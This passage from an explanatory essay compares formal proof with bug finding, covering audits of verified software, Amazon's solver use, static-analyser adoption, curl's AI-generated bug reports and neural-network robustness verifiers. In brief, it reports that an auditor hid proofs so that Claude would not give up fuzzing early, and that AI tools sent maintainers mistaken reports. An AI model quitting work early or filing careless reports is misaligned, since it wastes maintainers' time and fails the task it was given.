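| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributed protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interface code connects the verified part to the operating system, and its bugs broke assumptions behind the proofs. For example, Verdi's interface code worked only if each client request arrived in one piece, so the server crashed when a network read returned only part of a request. Verdi also erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

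IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to execute a repeated request only once. This bug did no harm by itself, because the server did so anyway. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The engineer used the same test when she deliberately broke the arbiter. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools were worse, because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

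One of Verdi's crashes happened in code that its tools had generated from the verified part. A function called itself once for each log entry that a slow server had missed. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the stack memory. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use, so even verified code can fail in ways its specification leaves out.

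The team searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the systems implemented their protocols. It did find many protocol errors among the known bugs of mature unverified systems. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list message about the study, Jones (2017) objected that the verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, given the same resources. The criticism is fair, because the study shows that the verified protocols were unusually reliable but not that proof was the most efficient way to make them so. Mature systems also have many more users to report their bugs.

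Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit that tests only the code and specifications around the proofs. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. They designed it after finding those bugs, however, so it may do worse on new ones.

### Audits in 2026

AI agents can now carry out much of an audit in a few days. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack from April 2026 on lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. They used Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. The auditor removed the theorems and documentation first, so that Anthropic's Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and almost 106 million executions, and found two bugs:

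- **In the module that opens ZIP archives.** Nobody had proved anything about this module. It relied on the size stated in the archive, so a 156-byte file that claimed to contain exabytes of data made it run out of memory.
- **In Lean's runtime**, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program may then read far more than 23 bytes into that space.

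The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but this is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because Lean prevents most memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem. The unverified archive module had none of its own either. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes wouldn't detect a violation. The theorem is also weak by itself. A library that never changed its input would satisfy it, so the proofs about the compression format have to rule that out.

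Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a September 2026 audit found a way to make Lean accept a false theorem. The bug involved a function that extracts part of a string. If the part starts far beyond the end of the string, Lean's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. A command called native_decide lets a proof rely on compiled code, so the auditors could use both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction. The bug was not in the small kernel that checks ordinary proofs, and Lean lists the reliance on compiled code as an extra assumption when a user asks what a proof depends on. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

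A dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen (also called CE Labs), seems at first to contradict the earlier audits. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Cryspen's Bhargavan had written in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied the same day with three examples in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

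The first example comes from ML-KEM, an encryption standard in which one step divides a number by 2^d and rounds to the nearest integer. A program can do this by adding half the divisor, 2^(d − 1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. The program in this case added the right constant, but the formal specification added 1,664, which is right for another step, where the divisor is 3,329. When d = 1, the number 0 should give 0, but the specification gave 1,664 ÷ 2, or 832.

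Since the program and the specification disagreed, any attempt to prove that they matched should have failed. According to Symbolic Software, nobody had tried. The build system accepted that module's proofs without checking them, although the project's status page listed the module as verified. Another module contained a false lemma, which stated that numbers from 0 to 4,095 all fit into a single bit. The default settings skipped the lemma's proof because the module was slow to check.

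The tools never checked the proofs that would have exposed these three errors, so no checked proof missed them. The program was correct in each case, so users weren't affected. Symbolic Software is a party to a bitter dispute, but it gives the file and line for each error, so anyone can check its claims.

Bhargavan's own history of HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code, agrees better with the earlier audits. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified support code, which has only about 1,800 lines. Such bugs can be serious. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026) gives a group of libcrux bugs, including one in an unverified wrapper, a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

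The gap is wider when engineers prove only a design. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, an account of verifying parts of a blockchain, explains that such a proof can catch design errors but miss bugs where the program departs from the proved model. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes the same point about programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in such findings.

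The audits suggest that proof removed bugs from the code and properties it covered, and that search found bugs at the edges of that coverage. The evidence that proof removed bugs comes mainly from CompCert and the distributed systems, where the auditors searched the verified parts hard. The two methods also complement each other, because a tester who knows what a proof covers can concentrate on the rest.

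### A billion queries a day

These audits show what proof can achieve, but not how much of the engines' work has gone into proof. In 2012, Bounimova and colleagues reported a total of 3.4 billion constraints for SAGE over about two years, which was a record at the time. By 2023, Amazon was using SAT and SMT solvers more than a billion times a day, according to Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*. In early 2026, Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reported about a billion calls a day for a single solver, cvc5, which at that rate would pass SAGE's total in less than four days.

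Many of these queries concern access policies, the rules that determine who can use data in Amazon's cloud. Suppose a policy has two rules:

1. Allow anyone to read the folder "photos".
2. Deny every request from outside the company, unless it is encrypted.

The owner believes that the second rule blocks outsiders. Amazon's policy checker, Zelkova, turns the rules into a formula, adds the condition that the request comes from outside, and passes the result to its solvers. They return a counterexample, an encrypted request from outside for "photos". If the owner deletes the exception for encrypted requests, the formula becomes unsatisfiable, which proves that the policy lets no outsider in.

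*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al.) calls Zelkova a sound mechanism for detecting misconfigurations, which makes it a bug finder with a prover's guarantee. Customers want to know that their data isn't public, and only an "unsatisfiable" answer can prove it. Zelkova's users therefore rely on the kind of answer that SAGE discarded.

The owner of an access policy often doesn't know what to ask about it. As *Stratified abstraction of access control policies* points out, a security analyst may be unable to tell whether a policy is too strict or too permissive. Amazon's Access Analyzer therefore lists who has access and lets the owner judge whether they should. Each entry describes requests that would succeed, much like a counterexample. But the list is reassuring only if nobody else has access, and that has to be proved.

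These proofs also depend on definitions. Zelkova classifies a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). A policy that allows fewer addresses can pass this test even if one of them belongs to an attacker.

### Volume, money or harm avoided

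Amazon doesn't publish how many of its queries are satisfiable, but as with SAGE, that proportion wouldn't settle what the queries are for. A better guide is which answers people act on. Developers use SAGE's counterexamples to fix programs. An Amazon customer may act on either answer, by correcting a policy or leaving it in place. In hardware sign-off, the team acts on the proofs.

Query counts are also hard to compare. Zelkova uses several solvers, so one question can lead to several calls. Whalen's total combines quick policy checks with barely solvable problems about code and hardware. Some of the newer queries are for search, since Amazon Science reports that the company has begun using cvc5 to generate tests in Kiro, its AI programming tool. Amazon's lead would be smaller if measured in machine time. If each call took a tenth of a second on one machine, which is only a guess, a day's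 billion calls would take about 3.2 machine-years, and Amazon would need about five months to match SAGE's 500.

Counting queries also undervalues proofs about programs that run many times. Amazon Web Services says on its security blog that its authorization engine handles over 1.2 billion requests per second. If engineers prove that the engine's code applies every policy correctly, that one proof covers all those requests without further queries.

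Money would be a better measure than a count of bugs, but nobody has published comparable figures, and the estimate for SAGE is largely guesswork. AWS describes benefits that a bug count would miss. Its engineers wrote a formal specification of one system, found a bug and proved that no others of the same type remained. The company says that automated reasoning also gave it the confidence to release updates every month or two instead of three or four times a year.

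In principle, proof and testing should be compared by how much harm they avoid, because both are meant to prevent failures, but this is the hardest measure to estimate. The Csmith study came closest to a fair comparison by testing verified and unverified compilers in the same way. To measure the benefit properly, researchers would also have to give proof and testing equal budgets, as Jones suggested.

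The claim that verification engines have been used most to produce failing inputs was plausible for SMT solvers in 2012, when SAGE was the largest reported workload. It is probably no longer true by volume, because the largest reported workload now includes a great many queries whose value depends on proof. Nobody has the data to tell whether producing failing inputs has prevented more harm than proof has.

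## Surveys and adoption reports: visible bugs and invisible assurance

Proof and bug finding are hard to compare partly because they leave different records. If a solver finds that x = 10 makes the x + 3 function abort, a developer can run the function on 10, see it fail, repair it and count one more bug fixed. A proof that the repaired function never aborts gives the developer no similar event to observe, and nobody can identify the crashes it prevented. The proof is also useful only if the specification covers the right failures and the tool works correctly.

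The work and the credit also go to different people. Whoever reports a bug gets the credit, while the program's maintainers have to check the report and usually write the fix. With a proof, the developers do the work in advance, and the benefit goes to users who never learn which failures they avoided. So even if proof and bug finding prevented equal amounts of harm, we would expect to hear much more about bug finding.

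The file-transfer program curl is an example. SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* credits the security company AISLE with finding six of the 18, including the oldest. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, has spent almost thirty years trying to keep such bugs out. In *The pressure* (2026), he admits he is jealous of projects that once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them then got enough money to hire several full-time engineers.

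### Selling a bug finder

Coverity sells a static analyser, a tool that looks for errors in source code without running it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) describe how they turned it from a research project into a product with about 700 customers. They deliberately made it unsound, letting it skip code that caused too many false alarms or was too hard to analyse, including whole files.

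Customers usually decided whether to buy after a trial. An engineer visited the company, ran the tool on millions of lines of unfamiliar code in the morning, and presented the errors that afternoon. A trial like this favours a tool that quickly finds bugs people can understand.

Even real bugs didn't always concern customers. Some developers dismissed memory corruption in important code because they expected somebody to call them if the program crashed. Others insisted that the tool was wrong, including one programmer who mistakenly argued that the C standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array. Bessey and colleagues found that developers commonly labelled reports they didn't understand as false alarms.

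In their experience, a false alarm rate above 30% easily caused trouble, because people began to ignore the tool and dismissed real bugs along with the false alarms. They aimed for less than 20% in their established checks. When they had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, they typically chose fewer false alarms.

An invented example shows why a sounder tool could sell worse. Suppose a customer's code has 100 bugs:

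| | Unsound tool | Sound tool |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 48 | 100 |
| False alarms | 12 (20% of reports) | 150 (60% of reports) |
| Bugs missed | 52 | 0 |

The customer sees the first two rows but not the third, so the unsound tool looks more accurate. If the developers stop reading the sound tool's reports, they may also fix fewer bugs with it. Missed bugs did affect sales when customers could see them. Some customers planted bugs to test the tool, and others checked whether it found a bug that had hurt them the week before.

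Deeper analysis had a similar drawback, because a developer has to repeat the tool's reasoning in their head to believe a report. Bessey and colleagues therefore preferred errors that took little analysis to find. For years they left out checks for concurrency errors because these were hard to explain, even though finding them wasn't too hard. They used their most sophisticated analysis to suppress false alarms, where users never saw it.

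Better versions of the tool could also upset customers. One company had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that version 2.4 found. After it upgraded, version 3.6 found 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work. Coverity therefore tried to have each release change less than 5% of the reported errors, which ruled out many improvements to the analysis.

This is one company's account of its own customers, who had been looking for a bug finder. Bessey and colleagues warn against drawing lessons from a single case, and they didn't try to sell a sound tool for comparison. Their account is good evidence of how people react to reports, but weaker evidence that a sound tool would have failed.

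### From Infer to Pulse

Facebook's analyser Infer came from research on separation logic, which extends Hoare's logic to programs that manipulate memory. Two of the researchers founded Monoidics in 2009 to sell the analyser, and Facebook acquired the company in 2013, according to a case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, by the people who developed and deployed these tools, describes a disappointing start. Facebook ran Infer every night on all of its Android code, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team thought that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false, but the developers acted on almost none of them.

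The team then had Infer comment on each code change while other programmers were reviewing it. The analysis was the same, but developers now fixed over 70% of the issues. They explained that reports about old code forced them to drop what they were doing and remember how that code worked, and that the reports were often about code they no longer worked on. Facebook had reported a fix rate of around 80% in an earlier post on Infer's open-source release.

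These percentages measure what developers did, not how many reports were true. During code review, any edit that makes a report disappear counts as a fix. The two groups of reports also covered different code, since the nightly runs included old problems and the review comments only new ones. Even so, a jump from almost nothing to over 70% is strong evidence that timing matters.

Facebook's experience also qualifies Coverity's advice against deep analysis. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Infer found an error whose explanation had 61 steps across several layers of function calls. OpenSSL's developers fixed it, along with the other 14 bugs the team reported.

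RacerD, a part of Infer, started as a proof tool and became a bug finder. It looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them writes to it. The Infer team planned to launch a tool in about a year that could prove code free of races. But the engineers of Facebook's Android app were about to split its News Feed across several threads and needed help sooner, so the team gave up on proving the absence of races and built a faster tool for finding them. The team later proved an opposite guarantee, that under certain assumptions every race reported by an idealised version of RacerD is real.

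In the year to March 2018, developers made over 2,500 fixes in response to RacerD's reports. They fixed about half of the issues it reported, a lower rate than for Infer's other reports, but said they valued RacerD's because races are hard to debug. One engineer said the News Feed conversion wouldn't have been feasible without Infer. He seems to have valued the confidence to change hundreds of classes, which is a form of assurance, although the tool proved nothing about the finished app.

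Facebook accepted more false alarms in security work. Its tool Zoncolan traces untrusted data through over 100 million lines of code. When it isn't clear which function a call will reach, Zoncolan considers every possibility so that it doesn't miss a path. Only the most reliable kinds of alarm go straight to other developers. The rest go first to security engineers, who look for all instances of a problem. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs Facebook recorded. Outside researchers and internal reviews found about 11 bugs that it should have caught. So the security engineers, who were responsible for missed bugs, were willing to use a tool that was closer to being sound.

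Pulse-X, the research version of Pulse, combines incorrectness logic with separation logic and aims to report only real bugs. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) gives "Don't Spam the Developers!" as the first axiom of bug catching at scale.

Pulse-X therefore separates *manifest* errors, which can happen however a function is called, from *latent* ones, which depend on the caller. The abort in the x + 3 function is latent because callers might never pass 10. Many of the crashes DART found in oSIP were also latent, since they required a caller to pass a null pointer. Reporting only manifest errors avoids arguments about whether callers are allowed to pass such values.

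Le and colleagues report that Pulse-X found 41 bugs in OpenSSL, 15 of them previously unknown. One OpenSSL developer answered a proposed fix by calling the report a false positive, arguing that the memory-allocation function never returns if it fails. Even with a logical guarantee, the maintainer still has to check the report. According to *Under approximation for Scalable Bug Detection* (2024), Pulse-X's fix rate was higher than Infer's in certain cases, so the gain from the new logic was much less clear than that from better timing.

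### When maintainers run out of time

Bug reports lose much of their value if nobody has time to deal with them. curl began paying rewards for vulnerabilities in April 2019, and has confirmed 87 and paid out over $100,000, according to Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*, an article on how AI-written reports have overwhelmed developers. But the share of reports that curl confirmed fell from over 15% to under 5% in 2025, when about a fifth of all reports were written by AI and obviously mistaken.

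In September 2025 the curl security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week. Assessing each report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025). The following January, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability (ITPro, *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project to*, 2026). Stenberg ended the rewards for reports at the end of January to remove the incentive for careless ones.

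The invented reports then almost disappeared, but the workload grew. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16% by April, while reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all the reports involved AI, and he credits the improvement to better tools. During one stretch in October, curl received about ten new reports a day (*[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). If each took one person four hours, they would occupy five people full-time.

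In November 2026, OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source programs for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so a year earlier it might have confirmed more than five.

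Moine and colleagues proposed that language models should have to prove that each bug they report is real. This would have helped with the invented reports of 2025, but it would have removed at most four of these 45. Many recent reports describe genuine misbehaviour that occurs only if an application combines curl's options in a way no real application is likely to. Even with a proof that the misbehaviour is possible, the maintainers would still have to judge whether it matters.

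The curl team can't ignore minor vulnerabilities either. If it refuses to assign a public identifier to a real one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will assign it. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team decided in October to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help. He acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the bugs before a fix is released.

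The reports were still worth having. The October curl release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and the team brought it forward because one was significant, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

### What volunteers' answers can show

Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects had seen the same increase in good reports. Developers from at least 27 projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, said yes. He calls the poll unscientific, and developers who had seen an increase were probably more likely to answer. The poll shows that the increase extends well beyond curl, but not what share of projects have seen it.

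Formal surveys can have the same limitation. Christakis and Bird's 2016 survey of developers at Microsoft can show what makes a tool annoying or useful at one large company. The 2020 survey by Garavel and colleagues covered experts in formal methods, who know what proof can do but have mostly chosen to work in the field, so their enthusiasm doesn't show how most programmers see formal methods. Neither group can count the failures that their tools prevented.

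Evidence of the burden also comes from sources other than volunteers. In March 2026 HackerOne, the platform that handles curl's private reports, stopped accepting submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, a reward fund for open-source software. It said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had changed substantially. About 80% of the fund's payouts had gone to finding bugs and 20% to fixing them, according to Root.cz, even though fixing had become the bottleneck.

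Not every organisation has seen the improvement in report quality that Stenberg describes. Garland (2026) writes in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that technology companies still complain of a flood of poorly researched reports. At HAProxy, which makes software for distributing network traffic, maintainer Willy Tarreau has seen people report the same flaw several days in a row. He argues, in a LinkedIn reply to Stenberg quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, that keeping such flaws secret until a fix is ready is now pointless because someone else with the same tools can publish them the next day.

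### Customers who pay for assurance

Assurance becomes visible when someone demands it before buying or approving a product. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explains that curl has no legal duty to fix flaws, but that some of its maintainers sell support contracts that include secure releases. He thinks those customers wouldn't have signed up without curl's record of quality, so they are paying partly for the absence of serious bugs.

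Regulated industries go further, keeping outdated tools to preserve an approval whose purpose is assurance. Bessey and colleagues often met makers of safety-critical software who still used decades-old compilers because changing the compiler would have required an expensive new certification.

But neither group was necessarily asking for a proof. A customer may accept a good track record, and a certifier may accept tests and documents. People may even treat a search that finds few bugs as assurance. When Anthropic's Mythos model found only one minor vulnerability in its first scan of curl, many people took this as a sign that others had already checked the code thoroughly. Stenberg mentions that scan in the same post where he reports that twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting the next release, a record for the project.

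## Neural network verifiers as generators of adversarial examples

Guaranteed safe AI would need a verifier that works on trained neural networks. A neural network passes its input, such as the pixel values of an image, through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. Many networks use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer.

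A verifier usually starts with an input x that the network handles correctly and a small distance ε. It checks whether the network gives a different answer for any input whose values are all within ε of those in x. Such an input is an *adversarial example*, a counterexample to the specification that the answer stays the same. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice. If no adversarial example exists, the network is *robust* around x at that distance.

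### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)
- score = h₁ − 2h₂

It answers "turn" if the score is at least 0.6 and "clear" otherwise. At x = 0 the score is 0, so it answers "clear". With ε = 1, the query combines these three equations with the constraints −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and score ≥ 0.6.

The score actually peaks at 0.5, when x = 0.5, so the answer never changes. A person can see this from a graph, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs. A verifier can instead proceed as follows:

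1. **Propagate intervals.** h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at most 1. This is above 0.6 and settles nothing. The bound is too loose because h₁ = 1 requires x = 1, while h₂ = 0 requires x to be at most 0.5.
2. **Propagate straight lines.** Between −1 and 1, h₁ never exceeds (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never below 0 or x − 0.5. These bounds keep track of x, and they limit the score to 0.75, at x = 0.5.
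3. **Test the worst point.** The real network gives x = 0.5 a score of only 0.5, so this isn't an adversarial example.
4. **Split a neuron.** The first neuron is *ambiguous*, because its input can be positive or negative. If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0 and so does the network. If x ≥ 0, h₁ is exactly x, and the bound on the score falls to 0.5. Both cases stay below 0.6, which completes the proof.

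If the network answered "turn" at 0.4 instead, step 3 would have produced a real adversarial example and the verifier would have stopped there.

This method is called *branch and bound*. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) outlines a verifier that combines interval bounds, tests of the worst point, and splitting in this way. The proof is valid because the bounds contain every output the network can produce, so, as *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) explains, if nothing in this larger set changes the answer, no real output can. Once the verifier has split every ambiguous neuron, the network is linear in each branch and the verifier can settle the query exactly. The method is therefore complete, but n ambiguous neurons can produce up to 2^n branches.

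### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes to choose between five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers were considering replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU neurons.

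Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked prototypes of these networks with Reluplex, a new SMT solver. Trying every combination of active and inactive neurons would mean checking up to 2^300 cases. Reluplex lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule while it looks for a solution, and repairs them one at a time. Only after repairing a neuron five times does it split that neuron into separate active and inactive cases. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, its bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

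Katz and colleagues first compared it with existing solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions. Z3, the solver behind SAGE, found none of them in four hours per query, and the best of the other existing solvers found three. Reluplex found all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. They then checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Time, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
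| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 timed out | 100 hours |

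In the 35 refuted cases, the specification turned out to be at fault. The networks were biased towards repeating their previous advice, a bias the researchers later judged acceptable. The other refutation took 11 hours. It concerned a requirement that, when aircraft have a large vertical separation, a network that last advised a weak left turn should either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". The solver found an input for which the network did neither.

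The study produced 130 proofs and 36 refutations, counting each property on each network separately. The proofs made the study useful for certification. The developers had already tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover a continuous range of inputs.

### What current verifiers can settle

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, whose seventh edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for either a correct proof or a correct counterexample, unlike in SV-COMP, where the two earn different scores.

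α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2025, according to its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*. It uses branch and bound, and computes its bounds quickly on graphics processors. To save time, it replaces a bent bound with a single straight line and tunes the slope, the "α" in its name. In the two-neuron example, it could use the fact that h₂ is never below α(x − 0.5) for any α from 0 to 1. A slope of 1 limits the score only to 3, while a slope of 0.25 gives the same 0.75 as before. The "β" part builds the conditions from each split into the bounds.

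Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give detailed results for the 2025 edition. The main track had 2,699 queries. α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 of them, refuted 1,082 and left 124 unsolved. Its results on some of the benchmarks, including two from a second track, were:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
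|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGGNet-16 (second track) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (second track) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

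Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, whereas Reluplex had needed about ten days of computing for a similar set and still timed out on five. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates an interface to α,β-CROWN that the company added to its commercial software in the 2026 release.

The sentence classifiers account for 647 of the 1,082 refutations. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network then classifies the list. The verifier searches a box of such lists that surrounds the lists for a sentence's rewordings. A counterexample is a list in this box that might not come from any actual sentence, so some of these refutations may be false alarms like those in the Motorola trial.

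### How many refutations needed a verifier?

A gradient attack searches for adversarial examples with much less computation than a verifier. It calculates which small change to the input would raise the wrong answer's score fastest, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the input back into the allowed range whenever a step leaves it.

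Suppose the two-neuron network returns "turn" at 0.4. An attack that starts at x = 0.2 climbs to 0.4 and succeeds. One that starts at x = −0.2 fails, because both neurons output 0 there and a small change to x doesn't change the output. Attackers therefore restart from many random points.

Many verifiers run such a search themselves. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the counterexamples come from a gradient attack that the verifier runs repeatedly with different settings. NNV, another tool in the competition, tests a fixed number of inputs before it attempts a proof. The competition awards the same points for a counterexample whichever part of the tool finds it, so the totals don't show how many refutations needed branch and bound. But several comparisons from the 2025 results provide indirect evidence:

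- **A tool that can't prove anything.** SobolBox samples the input range evenly and improves the most extreme points by local search. On ACAS Xu, it found 43 of the 47 counterexamples. On the nine main-track benchmarks it entered, it found 317 of 803. Most of the shortfall came from the sentence classifiers and a set of networks that encode logic puzzles. On the other seven benchmarks, it found 92 of 106.
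- **Similar provers with different refutation counts.** On the small image classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved 22 queries and nnenum proved 19. But α,β-CROWN refuted 131, while nnenum refuted only 4. The gap probably reflects how the tools search for counterexamples rather than how well they prove.
- **Networks that somebody had already attacked.** Before the contest, the designers of the vision transformer benchmark ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and removed images for which it found an adversarial example. None of the three verifiers that scored on this benchmark found a counterexample for any of the remaining 200 queries.
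- **A weaker attack beforehand.** The designers of a power-grid benchmark chose their settings so that a simple version of PGD would fail. α,β-CROWN still found five violations. SobolBox found three, so most of these needed only a better search.

These comparisons are imperfect, because a clean measurement would require running a strong attack alone on every query and counting the additional counterexamples the verifier found. They suggest that search methods using less compute can find most adversarial examples in networks of this kind. If so, a complete verifier is useful mainly for its proofs and for the few counterexamples that attacks miss.

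Consistent with this, *Falsifiers and Verifiers*, a blog guide to these tools, recommends attacking a network first, retraining it on the failures, and saving complete verification for critical systems.

### Attacks that use the verifier's strengths

Some attacks depend on proof. Suppose an engineer wants the *nearest* adversarial example to x = 0 in the two-neuron network that answers "turn" at 0.4. A verifier can find it by repeatedly narrowing the distance:

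| ε | Verifier's answer | The nearest example is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counterexample at x = 0.5 | at most 0.5 away |
| 0.25 | Proof | more than 0.25 away |
| 0.375 | Proof | more than 0.375 away |
| 0.4375 | Counterexample | at most 0.4375 away |

Further queries narrow the estimate to the true distance, 0.4. A gradient attack can only show that the nearest example is *at most* a certain distance away, because a better attack might find a closer one. Nicholas Carlini and others used Reluplex in 2017 to find minimal adversarial examples. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that researchers had used Reluplex to evaluate both attacks and defences. The exact distance shows how far an attack falls short of the best possible one, and whether a defence has moved the nearest adversarial example further away or only made it harder to find.

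The computation required limits this method to small networks. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) point out that finding the nearest adversarial example is NP-hard and that exact methods don't scale. Their attack keeps part of the verifier's approach but gives up the guarantee. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions where it behaves linearly. The two-neuron network has three such regions, with borders at 0 and 0.5. Finding the best point within one region is easy, so their attack optimises over these regions directly instead of following gradients. In 2022 Huan Zhang and others published an attack based on branch and bound, intended for cases where gradient methods fail.

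A benchmark called SoundnessBench tests whether tools can find such cases. Its designers planted counterexamples in a network and tried to hide them from standard attacks such as PGD. Each of its 50 queries therefore has a counterexample, and a claimed proof must be false. Three tools gave answers:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 0 |
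| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 32 |

This is the best evidence from the competition that a verifier can find adversarial examples that ordinary attacks miss. But the α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, so it knew how the counterexamples were hidden. The counterexamples are also artificial, and the result doesn't show how often trained networks contain failures this hard to find.

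### When the verifier is wrong

The 30 false proofs are a more serious problem. In the competition, a false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. If attacks can't find one either, the mistake may never be noticed.

Rounding is one source of error. Computers store most fractions and large numbers only approximately, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines.

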